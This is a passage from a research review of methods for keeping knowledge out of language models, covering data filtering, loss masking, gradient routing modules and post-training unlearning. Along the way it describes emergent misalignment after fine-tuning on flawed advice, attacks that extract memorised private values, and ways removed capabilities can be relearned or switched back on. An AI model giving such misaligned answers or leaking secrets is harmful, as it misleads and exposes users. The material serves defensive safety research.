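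Answers to open questions show the resulting blind spot more clearly. When asked how adults usually get botulism, a form of food poisoning, the unfiltered model gave contaminated food as the cause. The model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media, and the model trained with removal described a disorder of cell division. The document-filtered model's answer still linked botulism to food but got the details wrong. A user would easily notice the error about bullying. Some other answers were coherent but false, which is worse for a user who doesn't know the subject.

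### The 7,000-fold slowdown

Rathi and Radford report that token removal slowed the learning of medicine 7,000-fold in their largest model, which has 1.8 billion parameters. The number compares computing budgets:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical text

A 7,000-fold slowdown means that an unfiltered model could predict medical articles as well as the filtered model with 1/7,000 of the training computation. Document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30-fold.

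The researchers gave larger models proportionally more text, so training computation grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. By that rule, a 7,000-fold slowdown puts the filtered model level with an unfiltered one of about 22 million parameters (1,800 million divided by the square root of 7,000). Document filtering puts it level with an unfiltered model of about 330 million parameters.

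The smallest model in the main series had 61 million parameters and used about 1/900 of the computation of the largest, so the figure of 7,000 appears to come from extending the trend below the smallest model. The gap between the two methods is too wide for this to change their order, but the exact number is less certain than a slowdown of 30.

The number also doesn't measure how hard it is to teach the subject back. Fine-tuning on medical text needs only a small fraction of the original training. Rathi and Radford compared the filtered models with one protected by RMU, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to produce random activations on the forget data. In the largest models, restoring the medical loss to the level of the unfiltered model took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, but only 3 times as many after loss masking and 1.5 times as many after document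 filtering. The gap between removal and masking suggests that having the masked words in its input during training made the subject easier for the model to relearn.

They also measured the effect of label noise. Their best classifier disagreed with the original labels on 11% of tokens, and when they flipped some of its labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They could make up for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold so that it caught nearly all medical tokens and many harmless ones, but the model then needed more training to reach the same general ability. Masking only after the first 40% of training made the filter about ten times less effective.

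### Refusing questions about a missing subject

A developer who keeps a model from learning a dangerous subject will usually want it to decline questions about that subject instead of inventing answers. To test whether such a model can learn to decline, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models to refuse common health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tried new questions of both kinds.

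The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. Document filtering worked worst, because the model trained with it refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

The model with the least medical knowledge was the easiest to train. Rathi and Radford suggest that it learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is much simpler than recognising medicine. This would also explain why, in earlier studies, filtering toxic text made it harder for models to recognise toxicity. Most words in abusive text also appear in harmless sentences, so they are familiar even to a model trained on no abuse.

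If this is right, the model can refuse the missing subject as a whole but cannot make distinctions within it. A test with small models supports this. Probes separated medical from non-medical text about equally well in models trained with and without token filtering, but they were much worse at separating neurology from infectious disease in the filtered models. A developer who wanted to allow questions about vaccines but block questions about making a virus more infectious would need that kind of distinction.

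Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, argue that a model refuses more precisely when it knows the dangerous answers. They put a special marker before hazardous sentences in biology papers and masked the loss on the marker itself. They then fine-tuned the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker was present and to refuse the same questions when it was absent. The company running the model never supplies the marker to the public.

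Training with the marker lowered a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on the WMDP biology questions from 79% to 18%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing because refusals count as wrong. Ordinary refusal training lowered the score to 2%, but that model also refused 97 of 166 virology questions from the general test MMLU, compared with 33 for the model trained with the marker. When Lee and colleagues varied how many of the hazardous training answers were correct, the models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to refuse more selectively (a correlation of 0.54 across 24 training runs).

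Rathi and Radford asked models to separate medicine from everyday requests, while Lee and colleagues asked them to separate dangerous biology from closely related biology. Lee and colleagues also compared more and less accurate training answers, not filtered and unfiltered pretraining, so their study is only indirect evidence that filtering would harm refusals. Their method leaves the knowledge in the weights, and their threat model excludes attackers who have access to the weights, who are the attackers that filtering for open-weight models is supposed to stop.

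### Bad medical advice and emergent misalignment

In the studies so far, the developer could say which words or subjects were unwanted, but harm can also come from a less obvious feature of the data. One example is *emergent misalignment*, which is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow, flawed data. In the original 2025 example from Betley and colleagues, models fine-tuned to write insecure code gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as teaching material, so the flaws in the code alone could not explain it.

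Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, looked for the tokens responsible in a set of about 7,000 medical questions with fluent but wrong answers. TAME stands for Token Attribution and Masking for Emergent misalignment. The researchers used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that an earlier team had fine-tuned on this advice. That team had released the changes as an adapter, a small separate set of weights that can be switched on and off. Masud and Parvez gave each token in the answers the score

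s = log p(token with the adapter) − log p(token without the adapter)

A token whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4 scores log 4, or about 1.39. The calculation needs only the model's predictions, not gradients, so it takes little compute. A high score means that fine-tuning made the token more likely, but it does not prove that learning the token caused the misbehaviour.

The scores were very uneven. In Llama, the top 5% of tokens accounted for 32% of the total increase. Few of the top tokens were medical terms. Many were words that expressed more confidence than the advice deserved, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe", or that played down a risk, such as "just" and "unnecessary". Words to which the original model gave a low probability tend to score higher anyway, so the researchers also compared words to which it gave equal probability. The confident words still scored higher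 in Llama, but most of the difference disappeared in a Qwen model.

To test whether these tokens mattered, Masud and Parvez fine-tuned smaller student models on the same advice. They trained one version with the ordinary loss, one with the loss masked on the 40% of answer tokens with the highest scores, and one with the loss masked on a random 40%. Each student then answered eight non-medical questions 100 times. GPT-4o rated every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as emergently misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish.

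| Training of the student | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All answer tokens | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| Random 40% masked | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Top-scored 40% masked | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The misaligned answers fell from 69 to 3 out of 800 in Llama and from 36 to 1 in Qwen. The students trained with the targeted mask also stayed about as coherent as they were before fine-tuning, while ordinary fine-tuning on the bad advice made both models less coherent.

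A student that had learned almost nothing from the data would also have behaved well. To see what the mask had prevented, Masud and Parvez measured the Llama student's perplexity on 200 bad answers held out of training. Higher perplexity on a type of word means the student predicted those words less well.

| Type of word | All tokens trained | Random mask | Top-scored mask | Top-scored / random |
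|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident or dismissive | 7.1 | 8.0 | 29.4 | 3.7 |
| Other | 10.6 | 11.9 | 25.1 | 2.1 |
| Function words | 3.3 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 1.4 |
| Medical terms | 3.9 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 1.3 |

Overall perplexity roughly doubled in Llama, from 6.3 to 12.5, and rose from 5.8 to 14.4 in Qwen. The increase was mainly on the kinds of words that the mask had targeted. Qwen showed the same order as Llama across kinds of words, with ratios of 4.0, 3.0, 1.6 and 1.6. But we can't tell how much medical content the masked student learned without knowing the perplexity of a student that had never seen the advice.

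The random mask is also an imperfect control. It hid the same number of tokens as the targeted mask, but the top-scored tokens tend to be the surprising ones, so masking them removes more of the loss. In Llama, the top 10% of tokens accounted for half of the total increase in log-probability. The top 40% must then account for at least two-thirds of it, while a random 40% would account for about 40%. Part of the benefit may therefore come from weaker training in general. A random mask that removed the same amount of loss would help separate this effect from the effect of targeting specific tokens.

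Masud and Parvez call the study preliminary. They trained each student once, used small models and a single kind of bad advice, and relied on one judge. The 40% share was deliberately strong, and they did not test smaller ones. A developer would also have to fine-tune one model on the flawed data to get the scores before training another with the mask.

Masking the loss on a single kind of token can also affect a model's behavior. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model trained on text containing a special marker. In one version the developers masked the loss on the marker, and in another they trained the model to predict it. After further fine-tuning on risky advice, the version with the mask was markedly safer in tests of emergent misalignment. Why masking helped so much remains unclear.

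### Private data

The aim is simpler for personal data, because a model rarely needs to understand a private individual's phone number. In the Enron experiment by Kosireddy and Lucas, loss masking prevented GPT-2 from completing an invented email signature. When prompted with only a space, the model produced the full signature in 47% of samples after ordinary training and in none after masking. However, the researchers had inserted the signature themselves, so they knew exactly which tokens to mask.

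*Surprise Masking* (Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for such labels. The method, developed at OpenAI, runs the training text through a public language model that has not seen the private data. A password or account number is hard to guess, so the public model gives it a low probability. The method averages the public model's loss over short stretches of text, such as four tokens, and masks stretches whose average exceeds a threshold. It also masks surprising but harmless text, but this does little damage if the model being trained doesn't need that text to learn its task.

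The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with about 20 billion parameters, on programming conversations that contained 100 invented private values, each appearing in 100 conversations. An attacker saw about the first three-quarters of each value and had 128 attempts to recover the rest. The attacker recovered 66% of the values, at least approximately, after ordinary training and 2% after the strongest surprise masking. When the same amount of text was masked at random, the attacker recovered between 66% and 80%. Performance on the programming tasks held up, although those scores were noisy.

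Surprise masking could also hide identifying details that a filter for personal data would miss. Tyagi and colleagues gave ten invented users harmless coding habits, such as adding unnecessary brackets, which could identify the author of a program. The model showed a user's habit in 24% of tasks after ordinary fine-tuning and in 1.3% after surprise masking. The method works less well for deleting private data from a dataset before publication, because every harmless word it removes makes the dataset less complete. On a broad collection of personal information, its F1 score was 0.28, compared with 0.79 for a detector trained for the purpose.

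These results measure what an attacker can get the model to write, but masked tokens can also leave traces in the model's internal activations. Yuan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kosireddy and Lucas which found that these activations still encode the masked tokens' identity.

Blanking out a secret in a model's input can increase memorisation if the model is still trained on the full answer containing it. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) examines tasks in which a code appears in both the input and the answer, as when a model rewrites an email. If the code is blanked out in the input, the model can no longer copy it and has to memorise it. In a Qwen model that works with images and text, a standard measure of memorisation then reached its typical maximum of 14.29 after the code had appeared four times. When the code stayed visible in the input, the measure was 1.39 after 128 appearances.

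## Confining what is learned to removable parameters

Data filtering and loss masking act only on labelled text. Any text the labels miss still trains the whole network, and nobody can tell afterwards which weights it changed. With gradient routing, deleting the designated parameters may also remove much of what the model learned from unlabelled text on the same subject. The developer can also keep a version with those parameters intact for users who have a good reason to need it.

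### Expand, route, ablate

A transformer, the standard design for language models, is a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a block of neurons, which processes each position separately. In the backward pass, the gradient travels from the loss back through the connections between these components. Cloud and colleagues multiply the gradient on chosen connections by a number α, which can differ for every training example. Training proceeds as usual if α is 1 everywhere, but setting α to 0 on a connection stops that example's gradient from passing through it. The forward pass, which makes the prediction, stays the same.

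To remove a capability, researchers first add new neurons to some of the model's layers (expand). They then train the model from scratch and send the gradient from the forget data mainly to the new neurons (route). Finally, they delete those neurons (ablate) and train the model briefly on retain data to repair some of the damage the deletion causes.

Researchers tested routing on a 28-million-parameter model, using children's stories written by a language model. The forget data were the stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodlands, a fifth of the total. To imitate an imperfect classifier, the researchers left some of these stories unlabelled and treated them as retain data. Whenever labels were missing, routing raised the loss on forest stories more than filtering did. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, a forum essay that defends the method, reports that with half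 the labels missing, the loss rose by about 0.5 with routing and 0.3 with filtering. But routing also made the model worse at all the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed.

In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons at first did more harm to what they wanted to keep, raising the loss by 1.94 on ordinary web text and by 1.69 on the weapons-related papers from WMDP. They then repaired the model by training it for 32 steps on web text, and retrained it on two of the papers. After that, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on the papers, but only 0.03 above it on web text.

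### Absorption

When Cloud and colleagues left the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation, the loss on the virology papers was still 0.17 above its original level, almost as high as with those tokens included. The deleted neurons had therefore held knowledge about more than those 20 tokens. In another experiment, the researchers routed a single token, "California", to one of the numbers that a model passes from layer to layer. After training, the words most closely tied to that number also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed.

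They call this effect *absorption* and suggest how it comes about. Routing creates neurons that are useful for a whole subject, and these also help predict unlabelled text on that subject. This reduces the prediction error and therefore the gradient, so the rest of the network learns less about the subject.

A toy model with two parameters illustrates the argument. Suppose its prediction for forest stories is r + f, the right answer is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − r − f)². The developer will keep r and delete f. The loss has the same slope in both parameters, so an unlabelled story moves both by the same amount, while a labelled story moves only f. If labelled and unlabelled stories alternate, f moves twice as far as r, and training ends near f = 2/3 and r = 1/3. Deleting f leaves a prediction of 1/3. A filter would have dropped the labelled stories, but the unlabelled ones would still have pushed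 r to 1. In a real network, absorption can be stronger, because neurons specialised in forests may respond more to forest stories and so receive larger gradients from them.

Absorption requires the removable neurons to be active when the model reads unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues also tested DEMix, an older design that gives each category of data its own block of neurons and uses only one block at a time. Unlabelled forest stories passed through the block for retain data, which left the removable block inactive, and absorption did not occur.

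### Selective Gradient Masking

The original method blocks the gradient at a neuron's output. This cuts off the learning signal to everything before that neuron, including parts of the network that should learn from the example. It also fails to block all learning from the forget data, because the weights that carry the neuron's output onwards still change. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) corrected both problems with Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which computes the whole gradient normally, then sets it to zero for the parameters that should not change.

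SGTM divides the attention heads and neurons in every layer into forget parameters and retain parameters. It also sorts the training data into a forget pool, a retain pool and an unlabelled pool, which holds the documents that a classifier cannot confidently assign to either of the other two.

| Data | Forward pass | Forget parameters | Retain parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget | Uses all parameters | Update | Do not update |
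| Retain | Forget parameters set to zero | Do not update | Update |
| Unlabelled | Uses all parameters | Update | Update |

The forget parameters are set to zero when the model trains on the retain pool, so the rest of the network learns to work without them and deleting them at the end does less damage. However, absorption can't help with a dangerous document that the classifier has confidently put in the retain pool, because only the retain parameters are active to learn it.

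Shilov and colleagues first tested SGTM on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget data. They knew the language of every story, so they could hide as many labels as they wanted. They put the Spanish stories with hidden labels in the unlabelled pool and kept the retain pool entirely English. In each layer of a 64-million-parameter model, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons for Spanish.

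The filtered model's loss on Spanish dropped sharply as soon as the filter missed a few Spanish stories, while the SGTM model's loss dropped much more slowly. With 1% of the Spanish stories unlabelled, the SGTM model predicted Spanish almost as badly as a model that had never seen any. Its English was slightly worse than the filtered model's, and about as good as the filtered model's had been after 80% of its training.

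The researchers also varied how often the classifier flagged English stories by mistake. SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering did for most combinations of false flags and missed Spanish, and its advantage was largest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish. Filtering matched SGTM only when the classifier caught all of the Spanish.

To measure how much Spanish the retain parameters had learned, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish. When 20% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the SGTM model was trained on 144 million unmasked Spanish tokens. After ablation, its loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio of the second number to the first, here 0.7%, the *leakage*, which is 100% for filtering by definition. Leakage fell as the models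 grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

The figure of 0.7% may be too low. Deleting parameters can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to all Spanish words, which inflates the loss even if some knowledge remains. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their main results but not in their measurements of leakage.

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption directly by measuring gradients in a model trained with complete labels. They gave it new stories without masking and compared the size of the gradient with the size of the parameters it would change. Spanish stories would mainly have changed the forget parameters. But the retain parameters received gradients of similar size from Spanish and English stories, which a simple account of absorption would not predict. They suggest that the direction of these gradients matters as well as the size.

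### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

In the Spanish test the hidden labels were a random sample, and Spanish is easy to distinguish from English. Shilov and colleagues therefore tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on the English Wikipedia. Biology made up 3.7% of the text. Wikipedia's own topic classifier labeled each article with only its most likely topic, so an article about a disease might be labeled as medicine and still contain a good deal of biology.

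Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, while the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and the earth and environment. The filtered models trained for as many steps as the others, so they spent more time on the remaining subjects. The researchers converted each model's final loss into a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means that an unfiltered model could reach the same loss with 38% less training computation than it used. A negative penalty means the model did better than the unfiltered one.

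| Method | Biology | Related sciences | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

SGTM removed slightly more biology than the strict filter and kept more of the related sciences. It also removed slightly more biology than the weak filter, but lost considerably more of the related sciences. Some of that loss is desirable, because knowledge of biology helps predict text about medicine, but some is probably useful medicine or chemistry that the forget parameters had absorbed.

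Shilov and colleagues argue that SGTM offers the better trade-off because it has a higher loss on biology at any given loss on other subjects. This argument compares the finished SGTM model with filtered models from earlier in their training. A developer would normally finish training the filtered model, which would then have better general knowledge than the SGTM model. The weak filter also removed nearly all of the biology by this measure, and Shilov and colleagues concede that filtering might be practical then. They expect filtering to work less well for the most capable models, which may learn a lot from the few documents that a filter misses. When they fine-tuned the models on biology, SGTM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did.

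The form of routing mattered more than the choice between routing and filtering. On the same task, a model trained with the original form of gradient routing finished with roughly the same losses that the weakly filtered model had reached after 20% of its training.

The SGTM model would ideally perform well on biology before ablation, so that the developer could offer it to trusted users. But its penalty on biology was already 85%, probably because nearly all learning specific to the subject was confined to one attention head and 64 neurons in each layer. Shilov and colleagues tried a looser version with 256 neurons, which let biology text update some of the shared weights. The penalty before ablation fell to 30%, but the penalty after ablation also fell, from 99% to 88%, so ablation left more biology knowledge in the model.

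### Several removable modules in one model

A developer who wants to offer different capabilities to different users could train a separate filtered model for each group, but this quickly becomes expensive because every new combination of capabilities needs another training run. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to get the same result from a single run. They developed their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), at AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic.

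GRAM adds several small groups of neurons to each layer, one group for each restricted subject. The ordinary part of the network, the *core*, is always active. The output of the layer is

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

where E₁ is the core's block of neurons and the other E's are the modules. Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model reads virology text, it uses the core and the virology module, and the module always updates. The core updates only some of the time. When the model reads general text, the core updates, and a randomly chosen module is sometimes active and updates as well. This trains the core to work whether the modules are on or off.

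Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the simplest version, in which the core is frozen whenever the model trains on restricted text. In the experiments with real data, however, the core updated on about half of the batches of restricted text. Roland and colleagues chose this setting because stricter isolation weakens the model. They measured this effect by the *compute ratio*, the share of its training that an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss. A model with a ratio of 0.5 has the same loss as an ordinary model halfway through its training.

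A test with children's stories varied how often the core updated on restricted topics, from never to always. Going from never to always raised the ratio from 0.88 to 1.04 for topics that were switched on and from 0.69 to 0.89 for topics that were switched off. A developer has to choose a point between these extremes.

With an intermediate setting, GRAM came close to filtering on these stories. The model had 26 million parameters and a module for each of four topics. The average ratio was 0.77 with GRAM and 0.78 with filtering for topics that were switched off, and 0.95 and 0.96 for topics that were switched on. The high ratios for missing topics are unsurprising, since a model can learn most of what it needs for a children's story from stories on other topics. One test story began with a boy who hears a strange whirring noise outside his home. The model continued with a small, glowing alien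 in the yard when the module for aliens was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

Roland and colleagues then trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens for each of four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. They labelled each document by its source, so a virology paper from a biomedical archive counted as virology, while a web page about viruses counted as general text.

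With the modules switched off, GRAM had about the same loss on the restricted subjects as models trained on filtered data, and its general performance was close to an ordinary model's. GRAM produced five combinations of capabilities in one training run, while filtering took five. The four modules together added nearly 200 million parameters, though the model uses only those that are switched on. A developer who needs only one safe model would save no training runs by using GRAM, because filtering the data once would be enough.

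Roland and colleagues also compared GRAM with a strong alternative, in which they trained a model on the general data alone, froze it, and trained a small adapter for each restricted subject. When all the labels were correct, the adapters matched GRAM with about the same total compute. GRAM did better when several subjects were enabled at once. Its virology performance stayed the same with all four modules active, although it had never trained in that configuration, while the adapters performed worse when added together. Four modules that combine freely give 16 possible configurations.

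GRAM also had an advantage when labels were missing. In a test on a 400-million-parameter model, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from a random half of the training data. Filtering and the adapter method treated unlabelled text as general text, so the core learned from it. GRAM kept every module active for it and updated the whole network. With the restricted subjects switched off, the compute ratio on them was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both alternatives. GRAM's general performance was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99 for filtering. Roland and colleagues attribute the difference to absorption but have not tested this directly.

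### The trend from 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the main comparison at seven sizes between 50 million and 5 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text. The configurations they compared kept virology and removed the other three subjects. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and for both methods the compute ratio on the removed subjects fell as the models grew. In a small model, most of the improvement on any subject comes from learning the language in general. Larger models learn more that is specific to a subject, and Roland and colleagues suspect that this is why these models lose more when the data or module is missing.

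The ratio compares each model with an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues point out in a summary of the work that, in absolute terms, the larger models still predict the removed subjects better than the smaller ones. A falling ratio therefore doesn't mean that a larger model with its module removed is less dangerous than a smaller one.

The evidence is also weakest for the largest models, because Roland and colleagues trained only one of each kind at 2 and 5 billion parameters. At 5 billion, GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology with the module on. The researchers trace this to a change in how they combined gradients from small batches. In the smaller models, gradients from general text had diluted what the modules learned, so the researchers showed the restricted text three or four times as often to compensate. At 5 billion parameters, they fixed the dilution but still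 showed the restricted text more often.

### Restricting knowledge to trusted users

A safety system can't judge some questions by their wording. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might need the answer, but it might also help someone who wants a virus to evade the immune system. Wybitul proposes refusing such questions by default and answering them for users who have verified their identity or hold a suitable certificate.

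Removable modules could enforce this rule. In Wybitul's design, the model switches on its virology module when it needs the knowledge, and a separate program then checks whether the user has permission. An attacker who kept the module off to avoid the check would also lose the knowledge inside it. The design was untested when Wybitul proposed it. A developer can switch GRAM's modules on and off, but they don't switch themselves on in response to a question.

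*Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* takes up the same idea and lists 16 kinds of knowledge that a developer might want to control, including manipulation techniques and details of how the model was trained. Filtering would need 65,536 training runs to cover every combination. The essay also proposes using the modules for monitoring, for example by weakening the module for knowledge about safety tests and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Both uses assume that such knowledge can be separated from everything else, which is less plausible for manipulation than for virology.

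Verification also has drawbacks. Wybitul estimates that requiring it for every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of requests to a general assistant. Linking questions to real identities creates a risk of surveillance, and some legitimate researchers live in countries that do not issue the required certificates.

### Objections to routing

Routing deliberately produces a full model that has learned from the documents that filtering would have removed, so the developer has to protect that model from theft and decide whom to trust with it. The modules are designed to be easy to switch back on. When Roland and colleagues gradually increased a module's output from zero to its normal strength, the capability returned to about the level of an ordinary model. The problem is smaller for an open-weight release, because the developer can delete the modules before publishing the weights. Even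 without the modules, Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be as vulnerable as filtering to users who supply dangerous information in the prompt.

One reader of the forum essay argued that frontier companies will care most about performance, where filtering has the advantage. The later results partly support this. SGTM made general training about 5% less efficient, while the filters made it more efficient by freeing time for other text. GRAM did better than SGTM, with general performance close to that of filtering. The same reader thought the main benefit of routing was that developers could use it much more often, because it does not need complete labels.

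In the original method, unwanted knowledge could spread into layers before the removable part, because the gradient passes back through them and many were left free to learn from forget data. SGTM prevents this for labelled text by freezing all the retain parameters. GRAM partly allows it again by letting the core update.

Routing may also remove useful knowledge along with the dangerous kind. Material that resembles the forget data tends to collect in the removable parameters, and the lost knowledge of related sciences in the Wikipedia test is probably an example. If a dangerous skill and a useful one depend on the same knowledge, moving that knowledge to other parameters doesn't separate the two skills. Anthropic calls this a deeper open problem, and filtering has it too.

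Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) argue in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* that strict routing prevents a model from learning jointly from different sources and needs new parameters for every source that someone might want to remove. They instead give each source a random selection of neurons from a common pool. In a 1-billion-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, each of about 6 million articles used 100 of the 8,000 neurons in the pool, along with 500 that all articles shared. The method needs no gradient mask. Facts found in only one article tend to settle in the neurons assigned to that article, where other articles interfere with them less.

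Switching off an article's neurons removed most of the facts that appeared only in that article and preserved facts that other articles also contained. This would suit a newspaper that withdrew permission to use one article. It is a drawback for dangerous knowledge, because instructions that appear in several sources would survive the removal of any one of them. A developer would have to treat all the relevant documents as a single source, which would again require finding and labeling them.

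The evidence on labelling errors may also overstate how well routing would handle real ones. Roland and colleagues hid labels at random, as did Shilov and colleagues in the Spanish test. The unlabelled text therefore resembled the labelled text, which favours absorption. A real classifier may consistently miss one kind of document, such as dangerous instructions written in slang, and the module may then have learned nothing that helps to predict them. The Wikipedia test had more realistic errors, but routing's advantage over filtering was smaller there. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) studies monitors that systematically miss some cases and uses larger models, with 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in fine-tuning.

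None of the pretraining experiments used models with more than 5 billion parameters, and the main results for SGTM and GRAM measure how well models predict text, not whether they could help someone cause harm. Roland and colleagues don't know whether instruction tuning would preserve the separation between core and modules, because later training could spread restricted knowledge into the core or make the core depend on a module. They expect adding GRAM to a production system to take considerable effort. When Anthropic described the work in July 2026, it had not used GRAM in any of its production models and was not sure it ever would.

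## Removing knowledge after training

Filtering and gradient routing only work if the developer plans for them before pretraining. Unlearning starts from a finished model and needs far fewer labels. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) suppressed a model's knowledge of a whole language almost completely after labelling less than 0.01% of its pretraining data. Establishing whether such knowledge has left the weights is much harder than suppressing it.

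### The WMDP benchmark

Researchers usually measure the removal of hazardous knowledge with the WMDP benchmark, introduced by Li, Pan and colleagues in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It contains roughly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Publishing questions about how to build weapons would have been dangerous, so experts instead wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or is one component of it.

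Li and colleagues checked whether these questions were a reasonable substitute by testing two models on 122 biology questions that they had judged too sensitive to publish. The models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, before and after unlearning. A high score still doesn't prove that a model could help someone build a weapon, because that would also require combining many facts into a workable plan.

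### Gradient ascent

The simplest unlearning method runs ordinary training in reverse. It changes the sign of the update, so the loss on the forget data rises:

new weights = old weights + η × gradient of the loss on forget data

In the example from the first section, a model gave "all" a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for". One step of gradient ascent on the four scores, with η = 1, lowers this to 0.26 and raises the loss from 0.82 to 1.34. Most of the lost probability goes to "the", which rises from 0.33 to 0.47 only because it was already the second most likely word. Gradient ascent doesn't specify what the model should predict instead of "all".

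The loss has no upper limit, so gradient ascent has no natural stopping point and can ruin a model. Developers therefore usually combine it with ordinary training on retain data, a method known as *gradient difference*:

L = −L_forget + α L_retain

Here α sets how strongly the method protects the retain data. Lee and colleagues tried this on a 100-million-parameter model that had learned English and Korean. At the strongest setting, the loss on Korean rose from 3.5 to 35, while the loss on English rose only from 4.9 to 5.1. A model that guessed evenly among the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary would have a loss of about 12.5. To do so much worse than guessing, the model must at least recognise Korean text and assign very low probability to the tokens that belong in it.

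### Disturbing the activations

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) changes the model's internal activations instead of its predictions. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes the form now in use. The developer draws a random direction u, chooses a number c that sets how far to push, and trains the model on a loss with two parts:

L = ‖h(x_forget) − c·u‖² + α ‖h(x_retain) − h₀(x_retain)‖²

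Here h is the activations at one chosen layer, h₀ is the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, and ‖ ‖² is the squared distance. The first part pushes the activations on hazardous text towards an arbitrary point, so the later layers receive activations they cannot use. The second part keeps the activations on harmless text where they were.

The random direction has to stay the same throughout. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with a related method, a fixed random vector cut a model's WMDP score from 54.4% to 26.5%. Drawing a new vector at every step did not work, because successive updates pulled the activations in conflicting directions and undid each other.

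Li and colleagues first described the method under the name CUT. That version compared the model's activations for a prompt that called it a novice in a field such as penetration testing with those for a prompt that called it an expert. It then pushed activations towards the novice ones, rather than in a random direction. The forget data were the papers that the biology questions were based on and passages about hacking from GitHub. The retain data came from Wikipedia.

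| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, 7 billion parameters | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr after unlearning | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi, 34 billion parameters | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi after unlearning | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

Both models' scores fell close to the 25% expected from guessing, but dropped much less on MMLU, the general test. An older method, LLMU, lowered Zephyr's biology score by only 6 points but its MMLU score by 13. However, CUT changed the weights of only three layers, so whatever the other layers had stored about biology was still there.

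### Three explanations for a low score

An unlearned model may score near 25% because the knowledge is gone, because it has the knowledge but doesn't express it, or because it is damaged in general. Tests on other subjects usually reveal general damage. Without them, a damaged model can look like a success, because it answers hazardous questions badly and may keep doing so after further training. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about studies that judge unlearning by how far it moves the weights, since random noise also moves them a long way.

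Distinguishing removal from suppression is harder. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Unlearning has removed this fact if the final weights would have been the same, apart from chance variation in training, had the true year been 1949. In symbols, the condition is

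I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ the original weights, U the unlearning method and I the mutual information, which is zero when the weights reveal nothing about the answer.

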